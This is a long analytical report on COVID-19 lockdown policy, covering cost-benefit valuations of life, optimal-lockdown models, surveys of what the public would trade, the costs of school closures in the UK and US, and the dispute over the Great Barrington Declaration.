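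Large risks are also hard to value. Robinson and colleagues note that a typical person might pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but most people could not pay $100,000 to remove a 1 in 100 risk. On the other hand, people may pay up to twice as much to avoid risks they dread, don't understand or can't control. Rowell (2020), in *COVID VSLs and the Undervaluation of Pandemic Risk*, thinks the traditional values are too low for COVID-19 but still a useful starting point.

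None of the six studies put a price on lost freedom. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this loss was probably large and that analysts should count it. Suppose each of 66 million people would have paid £10 a day to avoid 90 days of lockdown, on top of any income they lost. That would add £59 billion to the cost, almost half of what Miles and colleagues thought the lives saved were worth. The £10 is a guess, and people who treat liberty as a constraint on policy would reject any such price.

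### How a model finds an "optimal" lockdown

The studies discussed so far assess whether a particular set of restrictions did more good than harm. Other economists built models to find the best lockdown, by adding an economy and a cost of death to the kind of epidemic model that Imperial used. Iwamoto explains the steps for building such a model.

A modeller first links infections to economic activity, since people infect each other while working and shopping. If a lockdown stops a share *y* of economic activity, one early model sets transmission at

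normal transmission × [2/3 + 1/3 × (1 − *y*)²]

The 2/3 stands for infections, such as those at home, that closing businesses doesn't prevent. The other term is squared because both people in a possible contact cut back. Stopping a fifth of the economy reduces transmission by 12% in this model. Another early model swapped the two fractions, so the same shutdown reduces transmission by 24%.

The modeller then defines the total loss that the lockdown should minimise:

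total loss = lost output + (deaths × value of a statistical life)

A computer calculates the week-by-week lockdown that minimizes this total. That lockdown tightens until the cost of a little more restriction would equal the value placed on the lives it would save.

A hypothetical country can tighten its rules in three steps, each costing £50 billion. The first step prevents 100,000 deaths, the second another 40,000 and the third another 10,000. Preventing a death costs £500,000 at the first step, £1.25 million at the second and £5 million at the third. A government that values a life at £300,000 should not lock down at all. At £2 million it should take two steps, and at £6 million all three. An economist could honestly call any of these policies optimal, depending on the value placed on a life.

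Published models show the same pattern. Alvarez and colleagues, whose work Iwamoto reviews, found that the economic loss worth accepting rose almost in proportion to the value of a statistical life. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19*, ran their model with and without a penalty for deaths. Without the penalty, a death only removed that person's contribution to the country's total well-being. When they also counted each death as a loss to society, the best policy was a stricter lockdown, with far fewer deaths and a slightly weaker economy.

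Assumptions about hospital capacity can also reverse the conclusion about whether lockdown was worthwhile. In a UK model from *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19*, lockdown cost more than it was worth, however long it lasted, if hospitals could take unlimited patients. With limited capacity, the average result was a net benefit for any lockdown ending between November 2020 and October 2021.

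Some of the policies the models favored depended much less on the price put on a life. Testing the contacts of infected people finds far more cases per test than testing people at random, so it prevents infections without keeping everyone at home. In one simulation that Iwamoto describes, random testing improved well-being by the same amount as a 0.12% rise in consumption, and contact tracing by the same amount as a 2.48% rise. Once there were too many infections to trace, though, a government had to go back to choosing between worse options.

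### What the public would trade

To weigh harms, economists mostly used values taken from wages or official manuals. Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical Dilemmas of COVID-19*, instead asked about 1,000 Dutch adults to make a series of choices between ways of relaxing the lockdown. The researchers described each option only by its effects, such as deaths, lost income and children falling behind at school, and used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each effect.

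To prevent one death, the average participant would accept 18 children falling permanently behind at school, or 77 households losing more than 15% of their income for more than three years. If each household had a net income of €30,000 a year, their combined losses would be at least €1 million. Older participants, whom the virus endangered most, were relatively unwilling to make younger people bear such losses to prevent deaths. Many participants also resisted options that combined more deaths with lower taxes, which suggests they found some trades offensive in themselves.

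*Public Participation in Crisis Policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) describes a much larger exercise from the spring of 2020. About 30,000 people advised the Dutch government on eight ways to relax the rules, such as reopening hairdressers and other close-contact businesses. An online tool showed them the likely effects of each option, including the extra pressure on hospitals. Participants generally wanted some relaxation, but not so much that hospitals became badly overloaded. They disliked relaxing the rules for only some groups, because they wanted decisions to unite the country.

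Participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as highly as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. They gave younger people more weight, but perhaps less than a strict count of life-years would. When Robinson and colleagues valued every year of life equally, preventing a death at around 60 was worth about twice as much as preventing one at around 80. Most of the 30,000 participants had volunteered, so they may not have represented the country.

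In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues used roughly half a million survey responses from 15 countries, collected from March 2020 onwards, to study how willing people were to give up rights for public health. Poorer and less educated people were less willing, as were people who had lived under communist governments. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry about health raised willingness by 68–83% of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese respondent.

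People also judged the same harm differently depending on what had caused it. In *Moralization of Covid-19 Health Response*, Graso, Chen and Reynolds (2021) asked Americans how acceptable certain harms were, including deaths, public shaming and police abuse of power. Participants found these harms more acceptable when they resulted from efforts against COVID-19 than from efforts with other aims, such as protecting the economy. In a second experiment, New Zealanders read a research proposal that questioned either continuing or abandoning the country's policy of eliminating the virus. They rated the proposal lower when it questioned continuing the policy, although both versions gave the same amount of information about methods.

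Graso and colleagues think that fighting the virus had become a moral cause. Judging people by their intentions makes some sense, and we blame an ambulance driver who causes a crash less than a street racer, even though the person hit is just as badly hurt. But someone deciding whether to continue a policy should count its victims fully even if its designers meant well. If scientists and officials shared the attitude that Graso and colleagues found, that would help explain Collins's remark that they had given other losses no value.

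### Is it wrong to price lives?

Many people find it repugnant to put a price on life, but economists usually reply that every policy implies one, whether or not anyone states it. Thunström and colleagues calculated that American social distancing amounted to spending $5.85 million for each life saved. That implied price is worth calculating, but calculating it doesn't show what the price should be.

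RealClearPolicy's opinion piece *COVID-19 is Forcing Economists to Rethink the Value of Life* (2020) objects more narrowly that what people will pay to reduce a risk depends on their wealth, so relying on it is like selling places on a lifeboat to the highest bidder. US agencies avoid the worst of this by using one average value for rich and poor. Robinson and colleagues point out that an average can also hurt poor people. If poor people bear most of a policy's cost, the policy may look worthwhile at $10 million a life even though they would rather have kept the money.

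Another way to avoid the objection is to compare deaths with deaths. In *Lives saved and lost in the first six month*, Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues (2022) compared the COVID-19 deaths that American measures might have prevented with the deaths that the economic downturn might have caused. They estimated that the measures prevented more deaths than the downturn caused, but the net effect on quality-adjusted life-years was unclear. The comparison didn't require putting a dollar value on life, but the conclusion still depended on whether a death at 40 counts for more than a death at 80.

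Surveys taken during an epidemic have a different weakness, because frightened people may make choices they later regret. Alsan and colleagues' results show that fear can strongly affect people's answers. Yet people who felt safe in 2019 might have underestimated how bad an epidemic would be, so calm answers aren't automatically better. A government could repeat the survey as conditions change and treat answers that stay the same as more reliable. It would also have to ask people who were losing their jobs or schooling, who had other fears.

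The most serious objection is that these totals combine different people's gains and losses. Greenstone and Nigam expected about 90% of the benefit of distancing to go to people aged 50 or older. Vanadia and Shaw (2022), in *Utilitarianism on the front lines*, argue that policies rarely benefit everyone, so any method of comparing them needs a principle for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Adding up the money is one such principle. They worry that policymakers may adopt principles hidden in a model without examining them.

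Economists often answer that if the total gain is large enough, the winners could compensate the losers. This satisfies the losers only if somebody actually pays them. Iwamoto's model assumes that the government uses transfers to even out the losses, and governments did pay many workers whose employers had closed. But money could not replace a lost term of school. Robinson and colleagues therefore want every such study to show the total and also who gains and who loses.

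## Why were schools closed for so long, and what did it cost?

Most of the burden of school closures fell on children, who were hardly at risk from COVID-19. Ferguson's team had estimated that the disease would kill 9.3% of infected people over eighty. For children aged 5 to 14, the UK's chief medical officers put the figure in August 2020 at 14 in a million. In a closing submission to the UK Inquiry, Disabled People's Organisations (2026), a group of three charities, quote the Inquiry's finding that governments closed schools "to protect the adult population". Children also gain when their parents and grandparents survive, so this doesn't make the closures unjust. But pupils could not vote, so the adults who stood to benefit made the decision.

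### Two days in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 SAGE still considered school closure one of the less effective single measures against the epidemic, but two days later it advised closing schools nationally as soon as practicable. The *Ninth Witness Statement of Professor Sir Christopher Whitty* (2025) describes how the advice changed. Whitty had warned SAGE since February that closures do harm, especially to deprived children. On 15 March he told the health department's top official that closure belonged at "the emergency brake end" of the options.

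By 18 March SAGE thought London could run out of intensive care beds by early April. Its modelling group expected the measures announced on 16 March to bring the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to about 1, and estimated that closing schools would cut it by a further 10–20%. Cutting a reproduction number of 2.4 by that much leaves 1.9 to 2.2, so the epidemic keeps growing fast, but the same cut to 1.1 leaves 0.88 to 0.99, so the epidemic shrinks. A measure that is weak by itself can therefore determine whether hospitals cope. The modellers told SAGE they did not know whether closing schools would bring the number below 1.

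Their estimate depended heavily on the assumption that children passed on the virus as readily as adults. Children made up only 1–2% of known cases in February, but others might have had infections too mild to notice. Pandemic plans assumed that schools spread disease because schools spread influenza, to which many adults already have some immunity. Woolhouse and the paediatrician Russell Viner, both advisers to SAGE, thought the modelling exaggerated the role of schools in spreading the virus.

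Officials had made few preparations. The UK government began planning for school closures only the day before it decided on them, according to BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary for England, described a "discombobulating 24-hour sea change". Whitty believes that ministers had known since February that schools might have to close, but they could have known this without planning for it. John Swinney, then Scotland's education secretary, told the Inquiry that his government had not assessed the impacts or considered any alternative to full closure, according to Tes, an education magazine.

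The first closure is easy to defend. Many parents were already keeping their children at home, and teachers had good reason to fear a poorly understood virus. Whitty thinks schools would have struggled to carry on normally in the first wave even if the models had shown no benefit from closing them. The Disabled People's Organisations, who criticise almost everything that followed, call the initial decision understandable. Save the Children's *Children's Rights in Covid Decision Making* grants that closures may have been necessary for a time. The serious dispute is about how long the closures lasted.

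### What advisers knew by the summer

On 9 July 2020 SAGE agreed that COVID-19 posed a low risk to children's health and that school closures were doing them significant harm. Early evidence suggested that children rarely infected adults at school and that school outbreaks mostly followed outbreaks in the surrounding community. SAGE saw a strong case for opening schools before other establishments. Its sub-group on children said that deciding which sectors to open, while keeping the reproduction number below 1, was "clearly a policy choice", and openly stated its own preference for opening schools.

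British advisers often talked about schooling, which does not fit Collins's picture of a profession that gave it no value. But they could describe the harm only in words such as "significant", while the estimates of infection came with percentages.

On 23 August, the twelve chief and deputy chief medical officers of the UK's four nations published a joint statement encouraging parents to send their children back to school. They estimated that 0.1% of children under ten with symptoms needed hospital treatment, against more than 4% of the general population. They wrote that very few children, if any, would come to long-term harm from COVID-19 solely through going to school, while many would certainly be harmed by staying away. The benefits of school clearly outweighed the risks for a healthy child, but reopening could also affect other people. The medical officers accepted that it might push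 the reproduction number above 1 in some areas, which might mean tighter restrictions for others.

England had already shown it was willing to put other things ahead of schools. It let pubs reopen on 4 July while most year groups were still at home, and Save the Children asks why. The overlap was short because the summer holidays began later that month. The weeks before 4 July mattered more, because only a few year groups had returned from 1 June.

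Parents who wanted to follow the science that summer could find scientists for and against reopening schools. At the end of May, Independent SAGE, a self-appointed group with no connection to the official SAGE, published a report implying that schools should stay shut. Whitty recalls that newspapers quoted it widely and that it circulated in schools.

### How long pupils stayed at home

*Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (Silva, Del Valle and Plank, 2025) lists only three countries that never closed schools: Burundi, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. Sweden is not among them because it taught pupils over 16 remotely from March 2020, but it kept schools open for younger children. Denmark closed its schools, then in mid-April became the first country in Europe to bring the youngest pupils back, in small groups that spent much of the day outdoors.

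| Pupils | Spring and summer 2020 | Autumn 2020 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, up to 16 | Open | Open | Mostly open, with some remote teaching for the oldest |
| Denmark, youngest pupils | Closed for about a month | Open | Closed until 8 February |
| England, most year groups | Closed from 20 March, about 14 school weeks | Open | Closed until 8 March, about 8 school weeks |
| Florida | Closed from mid-March | Open, in the last districts from October | Open |
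| Los Angeles, primary schools | Closed from mid-March | Remote | Remote until mid-April |

Most pupils in England spent about 22 school weeks out of the classroom, more than half a school year. Primary pupils in Los Angeles were at home for thirteen months.

Sweden kept schools open in the spring of 2020, which provided an early test of the danger to children. Jonas Ludvigsson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that 15 of the country's 1.95 million children aged 1 to 16 had needed intensive care with COVID-19 between March and June 2020, and that none of the 15 had died. Sweden had far more deaths than its Nordic neighbours in those months, almost all of them among older people, so its schools were open while the virus was spreading widely.

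### Parties, unions and infection rates in America

In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, urged school districts to start "with a goal of having students physically present in school". President Trump began demanding that every school reopen and cited the academy in support. On 10 July the academy issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions and the school superintendents' association. The academy still wanted children back in class, but now said officials should "leave it to health experts to tell us when the time is best".

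The academy had good reason to object when the president pressed every district to open regardless of local infections. But two weeks earlier it had weighed schooling against the risk, and its new wording left that judgement to experts, much as Cuomo had when he asked professionals to say when reopening would be safe.

In practice, school boards and state governments decided whether to open classrooms. Jon Valant of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared districts' plans at the end of July 2020 with local infections and local votes. Support for Trump in 2016 predicted plans for in-person teaching, but the number of new cases did not. In *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics*, Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found a similar pattern across about 10,000 districts. Districts with more Republican voters and weaker teachers' unions were more likely to open classrooms, and local severity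 of the epidemic explained much less. Districts with more Catholic schools nearby, which parents could choose instead, were also more likely to open.

These are correlations, and the explanations overlap. Strong unions are common in big Democratic cities, where many families lived in crowded homes with older relatives and were reluctant to send children back. A board that kept its schools shut may have been responding to the union, its voters or both.

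Republicans and Democrats may have valued safety and schooling differently, so partisan differences don't by themselves show that boards ignored the evidence. Suppose a Republican board was willing to open at up to 300 weekly cases per 100,000 people and a Democratic board at up to 50. They would often make different choices at the same level of infection, but each would still close when cases passed its limit and reopen when they fell below it. If infections had little effect on what boards did, different values can't be the whole explanation. Poor testing and the need to plan weeks before term started might also be part of it.

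The federal government tried to set a common standard in February 2021. On 3 February Rochelle Walensky, the new director of the CDC, said that schools could reopen safely without vaccinating all teachers first. The next day the White House press secretary said she had been speaking in a personal capacity. On 12 February the CDC published guidance based on local infection rates. Where there were at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, the highest of four bands, it advised reduced attendance for primary pupils. It recommended remote teaching for older pupils unless their schools could meet strict conditions. Most American children lived in a county in that band.

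In May 2021 the *New York Post* reported on emails between the CDC and the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. A conservative group had obtained them under freedom of information law. The union had seen the CDC's school guidance before publication, and the CDC had adopted some of the union's wording almost unchanged. One addition was a statement that the guidance might need updating if a new variant caused high transmission. Another was a provision on alternative work for staff at high medical risk.

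The CDC replied that it routinely consults the organisations its guidance affects. That is fair up to a point, because teachers would bear much of the risk and had a right to be heard. The published changes also did not change the infection bands, so the emails are weak evidence that the union used the CDC to keep schools shut. They are better evidence of a problem with calling the guidance science. Readers took it for a scientific finding about when schools were safe, but it was partly the result of a negotiation about acceptable risk. On 19 March the CDC cut the distance it recommended between most pupils' desks from six feet to three. Many schools had been unable to fit all their pupils in at six feet.

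### What closing schools did to the epidemic

Researchers still don't know how much school closures reduced infections. Governments usually closed schools while imposing other restrictions, and a 2022 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found the studies too limited in quality to separate the effects.

The Disabled People's Organisations argue that children spread the virus less than adults did, and young children much less. They cite a July 2020 review in which only 3 of 372 papers on children and COVID-19 confirmed that a child had infected someone. In New South Wales, researchers found two secondary cases among 863 close contacts in ten high schools. The review's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the world's schools had been closed for months and children had had few chances to infect anyone outside their homes.

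England's half-term holiday in autumn 2020 offered a cleaner comparison, since schools closed for a week while other rules stayed much the same. SAGE's sub-group on children found, with medium confidence, that transmission rose when pupils returned. But parents also take time off at half-term, so some of the change may have come from adults. Reopening schools also increased contact among adults, because parents went back to work and met at the school gate.

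Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd found a better comparison in Sweden, where in spring 2020 pupils in the last year of lower secondary school still went to class while those a year older studied at home. The two groups of parents were otherwise very similar. In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, they reported that parents of the pupils in class had 17% higher odds of a confirmed infection. The odds were twice as high for lower secondary teachers as for upper secondary teachers, who worked remotely, and 29% higher for lower secondary teachers' partners than for upper secondary teachers' partners. They concluded that open schools had done little to spread the virus through society, but that teachers needed better protection.

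British officials reassured teachers with different figures. The Office for National Statistics counted 18.4 deaths involving COVID-19 per 100,000 male teachers and education professionals between March and December 2020, against 31.4 among men of working age generally. For women the figures were 9.8 and 16.8. Teachers as a group were not dying at unusually high rates. But the figures are weak evidence of how dangerous a full classroom was, because schools were mostly empty for a third of that period and teachers tend to be healthier than average. The Swedish study is better evidence because it compared teachers with other teachers. UK medical officers thought that staff mainly caught the virus from each other. If they were right, schools could have cut the risk considerably by keeping adults apart in the staff room.

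Small differences in these estimates matter a lot because their effect compounds. Suppose England's lockdown of early 2021 lowered the reproduction number to 0.8 with schools closed. Eight weeks is about nine rounds of infection, so 100,000 infections in the first round would mean 433,000 in total. Suppose also that 30,000 people died of infections caught in that period. The table shows what would have happened with schools open, depending on how much of the reduction came from closing them.

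| Reduction due to closing schools | Reproduction number with schools open | Infections over nine rounds | Deaths that closure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 457,000 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 588,000 | 10,800 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 900,000 | 32,400 |

In the earlier example, closing schools to a million pupils for eight weeks prevented 400 deaths, or one life-year for every 2,000 pupil-weeks. England has nearly nine million pupils, so to match that rate, an eight-week closure would have had to prevent about 3,600 deaths. It would have fallen short if school closures accounted for 2% of transmission control, and easily exceeded that number if they accounted for 10%. Nobody had measured this share, the most important number in the calculation, so people who agreed exactly about the value of schooling could still disagree about closing schools in January 2021. The calculation overstates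 the loss, since pupils learned something at home, and it ignores the option of closing something else instead.

There was a strong argument for closing schools in January 2021. The Alpha variant was spreading faster than its predecessors, and nobody knew how much faster it would spread in schools. Vaccination had also begun, so delaying an infection by eight weeks often prevented it altogether. The argument for earlier closures was weaker in that respect.

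In April 2020, SAGE's experts asked for better data on transmission in schools. The Disabled People's Organisations accept that a temporary precaution was needed, but blame ministers and advisers for not urgently seeking evidence on whether it should continue. They also list measures that officials could have modelled, such as alternating half-classes, improving ventilation and closing schools only where infections were high.

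### What pupils lost

Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*. They found that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 of a standard deviation (margin of error 0.10 to 0.17), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the pre-pandemic range to about the 44th percentile. The deficit appeared early in the pandemic and, according to Scimex's *Over one third of a year's learning lost to COVID-19 pandemic*, lasted until at least mid-2022. It was larger in maths than in reading, and particularly large among poorer children.

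The University of Oxford's *More than one third of year's learning lost in pandemic* puts the loss at about 35% of what pupils learn in a normal school year. This figure is converted from a loss of 0.14 standard deviations, assuming that pupils normally gain 0.4 standard deviations a year (0.14 ÷ 0.4 = 0.35).

In a 2025 study, Maciej Jakubowski, Tomasz Gajderowicz and Harry Patrinos compared each country's 2022 results in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, with its earlier trend, because scores had been falling in many places before the pandemic. Maths scores were 0.14 of a standard deviation below the trend, a gap they equated with seven months of learning. The same gap would equal about three and a half months under the conversion used in the meta-analysis. The estimates differ almost entirely because the researchers made different assumptions about how much pupils learn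 in an ordinary year, so the months reported in headlines are much less certain than the test scores behind them.

Neither study shows that school closures caused the whole loss, because pupils also missed lessons when they were ill or isolating, and some had parents who had lost work. Sweden's results should show how much pupils lost when schools stayed open, but they conflict. Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues examined reading tests taken by about 97,000 Swedish children in the first three years of primary school and found no loss, even among poorer pupils. Yet Sweden's PISA maths score fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022, more than the average OECD fall of 15. The two sets of results cover different ages and subjects, and the 15-year-olds who took PISA had had more disruption in the second winter. The OECD saw no clear difference in trends between countries with short and long closures,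 although Jakubowski and colleagues found larger losses in schools that had closed for longer.

Comparisons within one country are more convincing, because the tests and much else about the pandemic are the same. Rebecca Jack, Clare Halloran, James Okun and Emily Oster compared neighbouring districts in 11 American states. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of pupils passing state maths tests fell by 12.8 percentage points on average. The fall was 13.4 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person than in those that taught fully online. In English, the difference was 8.3 points.

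Remote teaching also widened inequality. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues followed 2.1 million pupils in 10,000 American schools. The maths gap between rich and poor schools grew in districts that taught remotely, because pupils in poor schools fell furthest behind there, but it did not grow in districts that stayed in person. Many of the remote districts were in cities whose school boards had kept classrooms shut to protect vulnerable families, and the communities they protected tended to lose the most learning.

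Recovery has been slow. The Education Recovery Scorecard, a project by researchers at Harvard and Stanford, reported in February 2025 that the average American pupil was still nearly half a grade behind 2019 levels in maths and reading. Districts in the richest tenth were almost four times as likely as those in the poorest tenth to have recovered in both subjects. In England, 62% of pupils leaving primary school in 2025 reached the expected standard in reading, writing and maths, compared with 65% in 2019. The 2025 pupils were in their first years of school when classrooms closed. Closures do not explain all of this, since absence has stayed high in both countries and American reading scores were already falling before 2020.

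Other losses are harder to measure. A survey found that one in six English children aged 5 to 16 probably had a mental disorder in 2020, up from one in nine in 2017, but it could not separate the effect of closed schools from that of the pandemic. Some disabled pupils also received speech therapy or physiotherapy at school. England kept school places for children with a formal education, health and care plan, but another 1.1 million children received special needs support without one. The Disabled People's Organisations argue that schools had so few pupils that they could have taken many of these children.

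### What a model would have to include

SAGE's modelling group could have tested whether they were right. In March 2020 it told SAGE that keeping schools open for a small number of pupils would preserve most of the benefit of closing them, but that there was too much uncertainty to model the size of the effect. That was a reasonable answer in the week schools closed. By the summer the group had better data, and ministers needed to know how many more pupils schools could admit.

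Silva and colleagues advise modellers to change which policies they compare, which outcomes they report and how far ahead they look.

Most models compare closed schools with open ones. Silva and colleagues want modellers to add other options a minister might choose, such as closing only secondary schools, staggering the return, or closing bars and restaurants instead. If a model leaves out closing bars and restaurants, school closure can look necessary when it is only one way to reach a target.

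They also want separate results for different groups. A model that separates people by age can show the deaths prevented and the school days lost in each age group. In the earlier example, the single total of 4,000 life-years would become a table in which nearly all the life-years belonged to people over sixty and all the lost weeks to people under eighteen. The model could also separate out pupils who had no computer, or who lived with a grandparent who looked after them and might catch the virus from them.

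As in Report 9, the estimated effect of closing schools depends on how long a period the model covers. Silva and colleagues suggest running the model past the end of the closure and reporting how many people could still catch the virus, so that postponed infections don't count as prevented.

Some harms, such as loneliness, can't go into the equations because nobody has a good way to convert them into the units of a hospital forecast, and an arbitrary conversion could mislead more than leaving them out. Silva and colleagues want teachers, parents and social scientists to describe these harms in detail, and modellers to present the descriptions alongside their results. Modellers should also list the conclusions that readers can't draw from those results. For the March estimate, that list might have included "closing schools does more good than harm" and "opening them to a third of pupils would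 be unsafe".

The proposal would have been hard to carry out in two days, and the authors say modellers should build these partnerships before an emergency. They also accept that, even with these partnerships, someone must still decide how to weigh lost schooling against deaths. Parents and teachers on a modelling team could help make that decision visible, but they would bring their own interests to it, as the American union did.

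### Who considered the children?

The Inquiry's report on decision-making severely criticised how governments handled school closures, according to a summary by Children's Rights Alliance for England, *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, contrasted the long deliberation over a possible London lockdown with the hasty decision to close schools. Ministers had limited evidence that closing them would curb infections. None of the UK's four governments systematically considered how its measures would affect vulnerable groups, and none was ready to educate most children at home. England made no formal assessment of how closure would affect children's rights "in spite of the enormity of that decision". Michael Gove, a senior minister at the time, admitted that the government had paid too little attention to children.

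Hallett also found that closing schools removed a protection that ministers should have expected children to need. A child at home all day with a violent parent has no teacher to notice bruises or hunger. Reports from China and Italy had already shown domestic abuse rising under lockdown.

The limit on social gatherings in autumn 2020 shows that more scientific advice would not always have helped. Scotland exempted children under 12 from its "rule of six", and Wales had exempted those under 11 from social distancing. SAGE and some ministers pressed for an exemption in England too, but those at the top of the government refused because they wanted a rule that was simple to communicate. As a result, children in England lost time playing with friends.

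The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet published its report on children and young people. It interviewed 600 people aged 9 to 22 for *Life changed so quickly* (2025) and held four weeks of hearings that autumn. *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026) puts publication in the first half of 2027. In the report, Hallett will have to judge the school closure of January 2021, on which the two politicians most responsible disagree. Williamson told her that it was "not required" and called it a panicked decision that did not put children's interests first. Johnson rejects that description.

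## What was the backlash, and what caused it?

Some of the earliest public opponents of lockdown were scientists. In October 2020, as a second wave spread through Europe, two groups of scientists published short, rival statements about what governments should do next. The dispute later reached state legislatures, courts and elections. By February 2026, one of the scientists who had opposed lockdown was running the National Institutes of Health and, temporarily, the CDC.

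### Two statements in October 2020

Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* on 4 October 2020. They wrote it in Massachusetts at a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank that blamed a global emergency on governments' "unprecedented use of state compulsion".

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya proposed focused protection, in which governments would shield the people most at risk and let others live normally. The virus would then spread among people unlikely to die of it until enough of them were immune for new infections to level off, which epidemiologists call herd immunity. Nursing homes would use staff who had already recovered and test everyone else often. Retired people would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. Schools, universities,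 restaurants and theatres would reopen at once.

Their main reasons were that the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young, and that lockdowns were also doing damage. They said this damage included missed childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings, and that the working class and the young bore most of it.

The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that almost 6,300 scientists and medical practitioners had signed within three days. By August 2023 the website claimed about 937,000 signatures, but signers ticked a box to say whether they were scientists, practitioners or concerned citizens, so the total is a poor measure of expert opinion. The list of named co-signers is a better guide, and includes Jonas Ludvigsson, who led the Swedish study of children in intensive care, and Simon Wood, the statistician who later questioned the estimates of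 lockdown's effect.

Alwan, Burgess and colleagues replied in the Lancet on 14 October with *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), known as the John Snow Memorandum. Its 31 authors included Rochelle Walensky, who became director of the CDC three months later. They warned that COVID-19's infection fatality rate was several times that of seasonal influenza, that the disease could leave young, healthy people ill for months, and that nobody knew how long immunity lasted. They wanted governments to keep infections low until vaccines arrived, which they expected within months.

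The memorandum did not advocate permanent lockdown. Pimenta, a doctor who signed it, called lockdowns "a last resort", and the memorandum cited Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand, where controlling the virus had let people return to nearly normal lives.

### Could governments have shielded the vulnerable?

The dispute depended heavily on a factual question, whether a government could keep the virus away from vulnerable people while it spread among everyone else. Suppose an uncontrolled epidemic would kill 500,000 people, 450,000 of them vulnerable, and that shielding the vulnerable would not change the number of deaths among the rest.

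| Infections among the vulnerable that shielding prevents | Deaths among the vulnerable | Deaths among others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 225,000 | 50,000 | 275,000 |
| 80% | 90,000 | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| 95% | 22,500 | 50,000 | 72,500 |

More than 80,000 people died of COVID-19 in the UK between October 2020 and the end of March 2021, even with the government's restrictions. Someone who expected nearly perfect shielding could therefore think that focused protection would cause no more deaths and spare most people the restrictions, while anyone who expected shielding to prevent half the infections would predict a catastrophe.

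Shielding gets harder as infections rise. If 0.1% of working-age adults are infectious, the chance that at least one of a care home's 50 staff is infectious on a given day is about 5%. If 2% are infectious, it is 64%. The precautions in the Declaration would reduce that to about 10% if half the staff were immune and tests caught four in five infections among the others. But rapid tests were scarce in October 2020, and most vulnerable people lived in ordinary homes, often with someone who went to work or school. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya said that suitable measures for such households existed, but did not list them in the Declaration.

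The two sides also disagreed about how many people needed shielding. The memorandum put the share as high as 30% in some regions. Parmet's *Reflections and Revisionism* (Michigan Law Review, 2026) cites an estimate that over 176 million Americans, more than half the population, have at least one condition that puts them at high risk. That number is too large to be a fair test of the proposal, since it includes many young people with common conditions whose risk of death was far below that of a healthy 80-year-old. But even Americans over 65 numbered more than 50 million.

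Sweden kept much of ordinary life going in the spring of 2020 while trying to protect the elderly, but many residents of its care homes died. In December 2020 an official Swedish commission concluded that the attempt to protect the elderly had failed, mainly because of the general spread of the virus. Khalife and VanGennep (2021), in *COVID-19 herd immunity in the absence of a vaccine*, argued that gaps in protection made shielding difficult, and that dozens of countries had shown containment to be possible. But care homes in England also had many deaths in the spring of 2020, even though the whole country was locked down.

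The timing of vaccines mattered at least as much, because postponing infections is worth far more if a vaccine is only months away. In *COVID-19*, an essay explaining why he signed the Declaration, Hulme wrote that a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. The UK approved a vaccine two months later. The essay *The COVID-19 pandemic* suggests that the conflict would have become more important if vaccines had taken another two or three years. The memorandum was right on this question, though in October nobody had yet published the results of a large vaccine trial.

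### Who should carry the burden?

Some of the disagreement would have remained even if both sides had agreed about shielding and vaccines.

| Question | Declaration | Memorandum | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a government shield vulnerable people during a large epidemic? | Yes, with enough effort | No | Evidence |
| Can policy rely on a vaccine arriving soon? | No | Yes | Trial results |
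| Who should change how they live? | Mainly people at high risk, with help | Everyone, until infections are low | A judgement about fairness |
| How much ordinary life is worth giving up to prevent a death? | Less than governments were demanding | More, if it keeps infections under control | A judgement about value |

Parmet and the Declaration both raise reasonable complaints about fairness. Parmet objects that focused protection required no sacrifice from the people least at risk. She argues that because people can infect one another, the young and healthy owe something to the old and sick. The Declaration objects that lockdowns were unfair to workers and children. A lawyer could wait at home for a vaccine, while the warehouse worker who packed her shopping had to go out to work and his children missed school.

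Neither group said where its expertise stopped. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya introduced themselves as epidemiologists and public health scientists, then called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice" and their own plan the most compassionate one. Their opponents put "scientific consensus" in the title of a policy recommendation. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, was more open about his reasons. *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse* quotes him as saying that letting a dangerous and poorly understood virus run free was "simply unethical", a judgment people could disagree with without disputing any epidemiology.

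### How officials treated the dissenters

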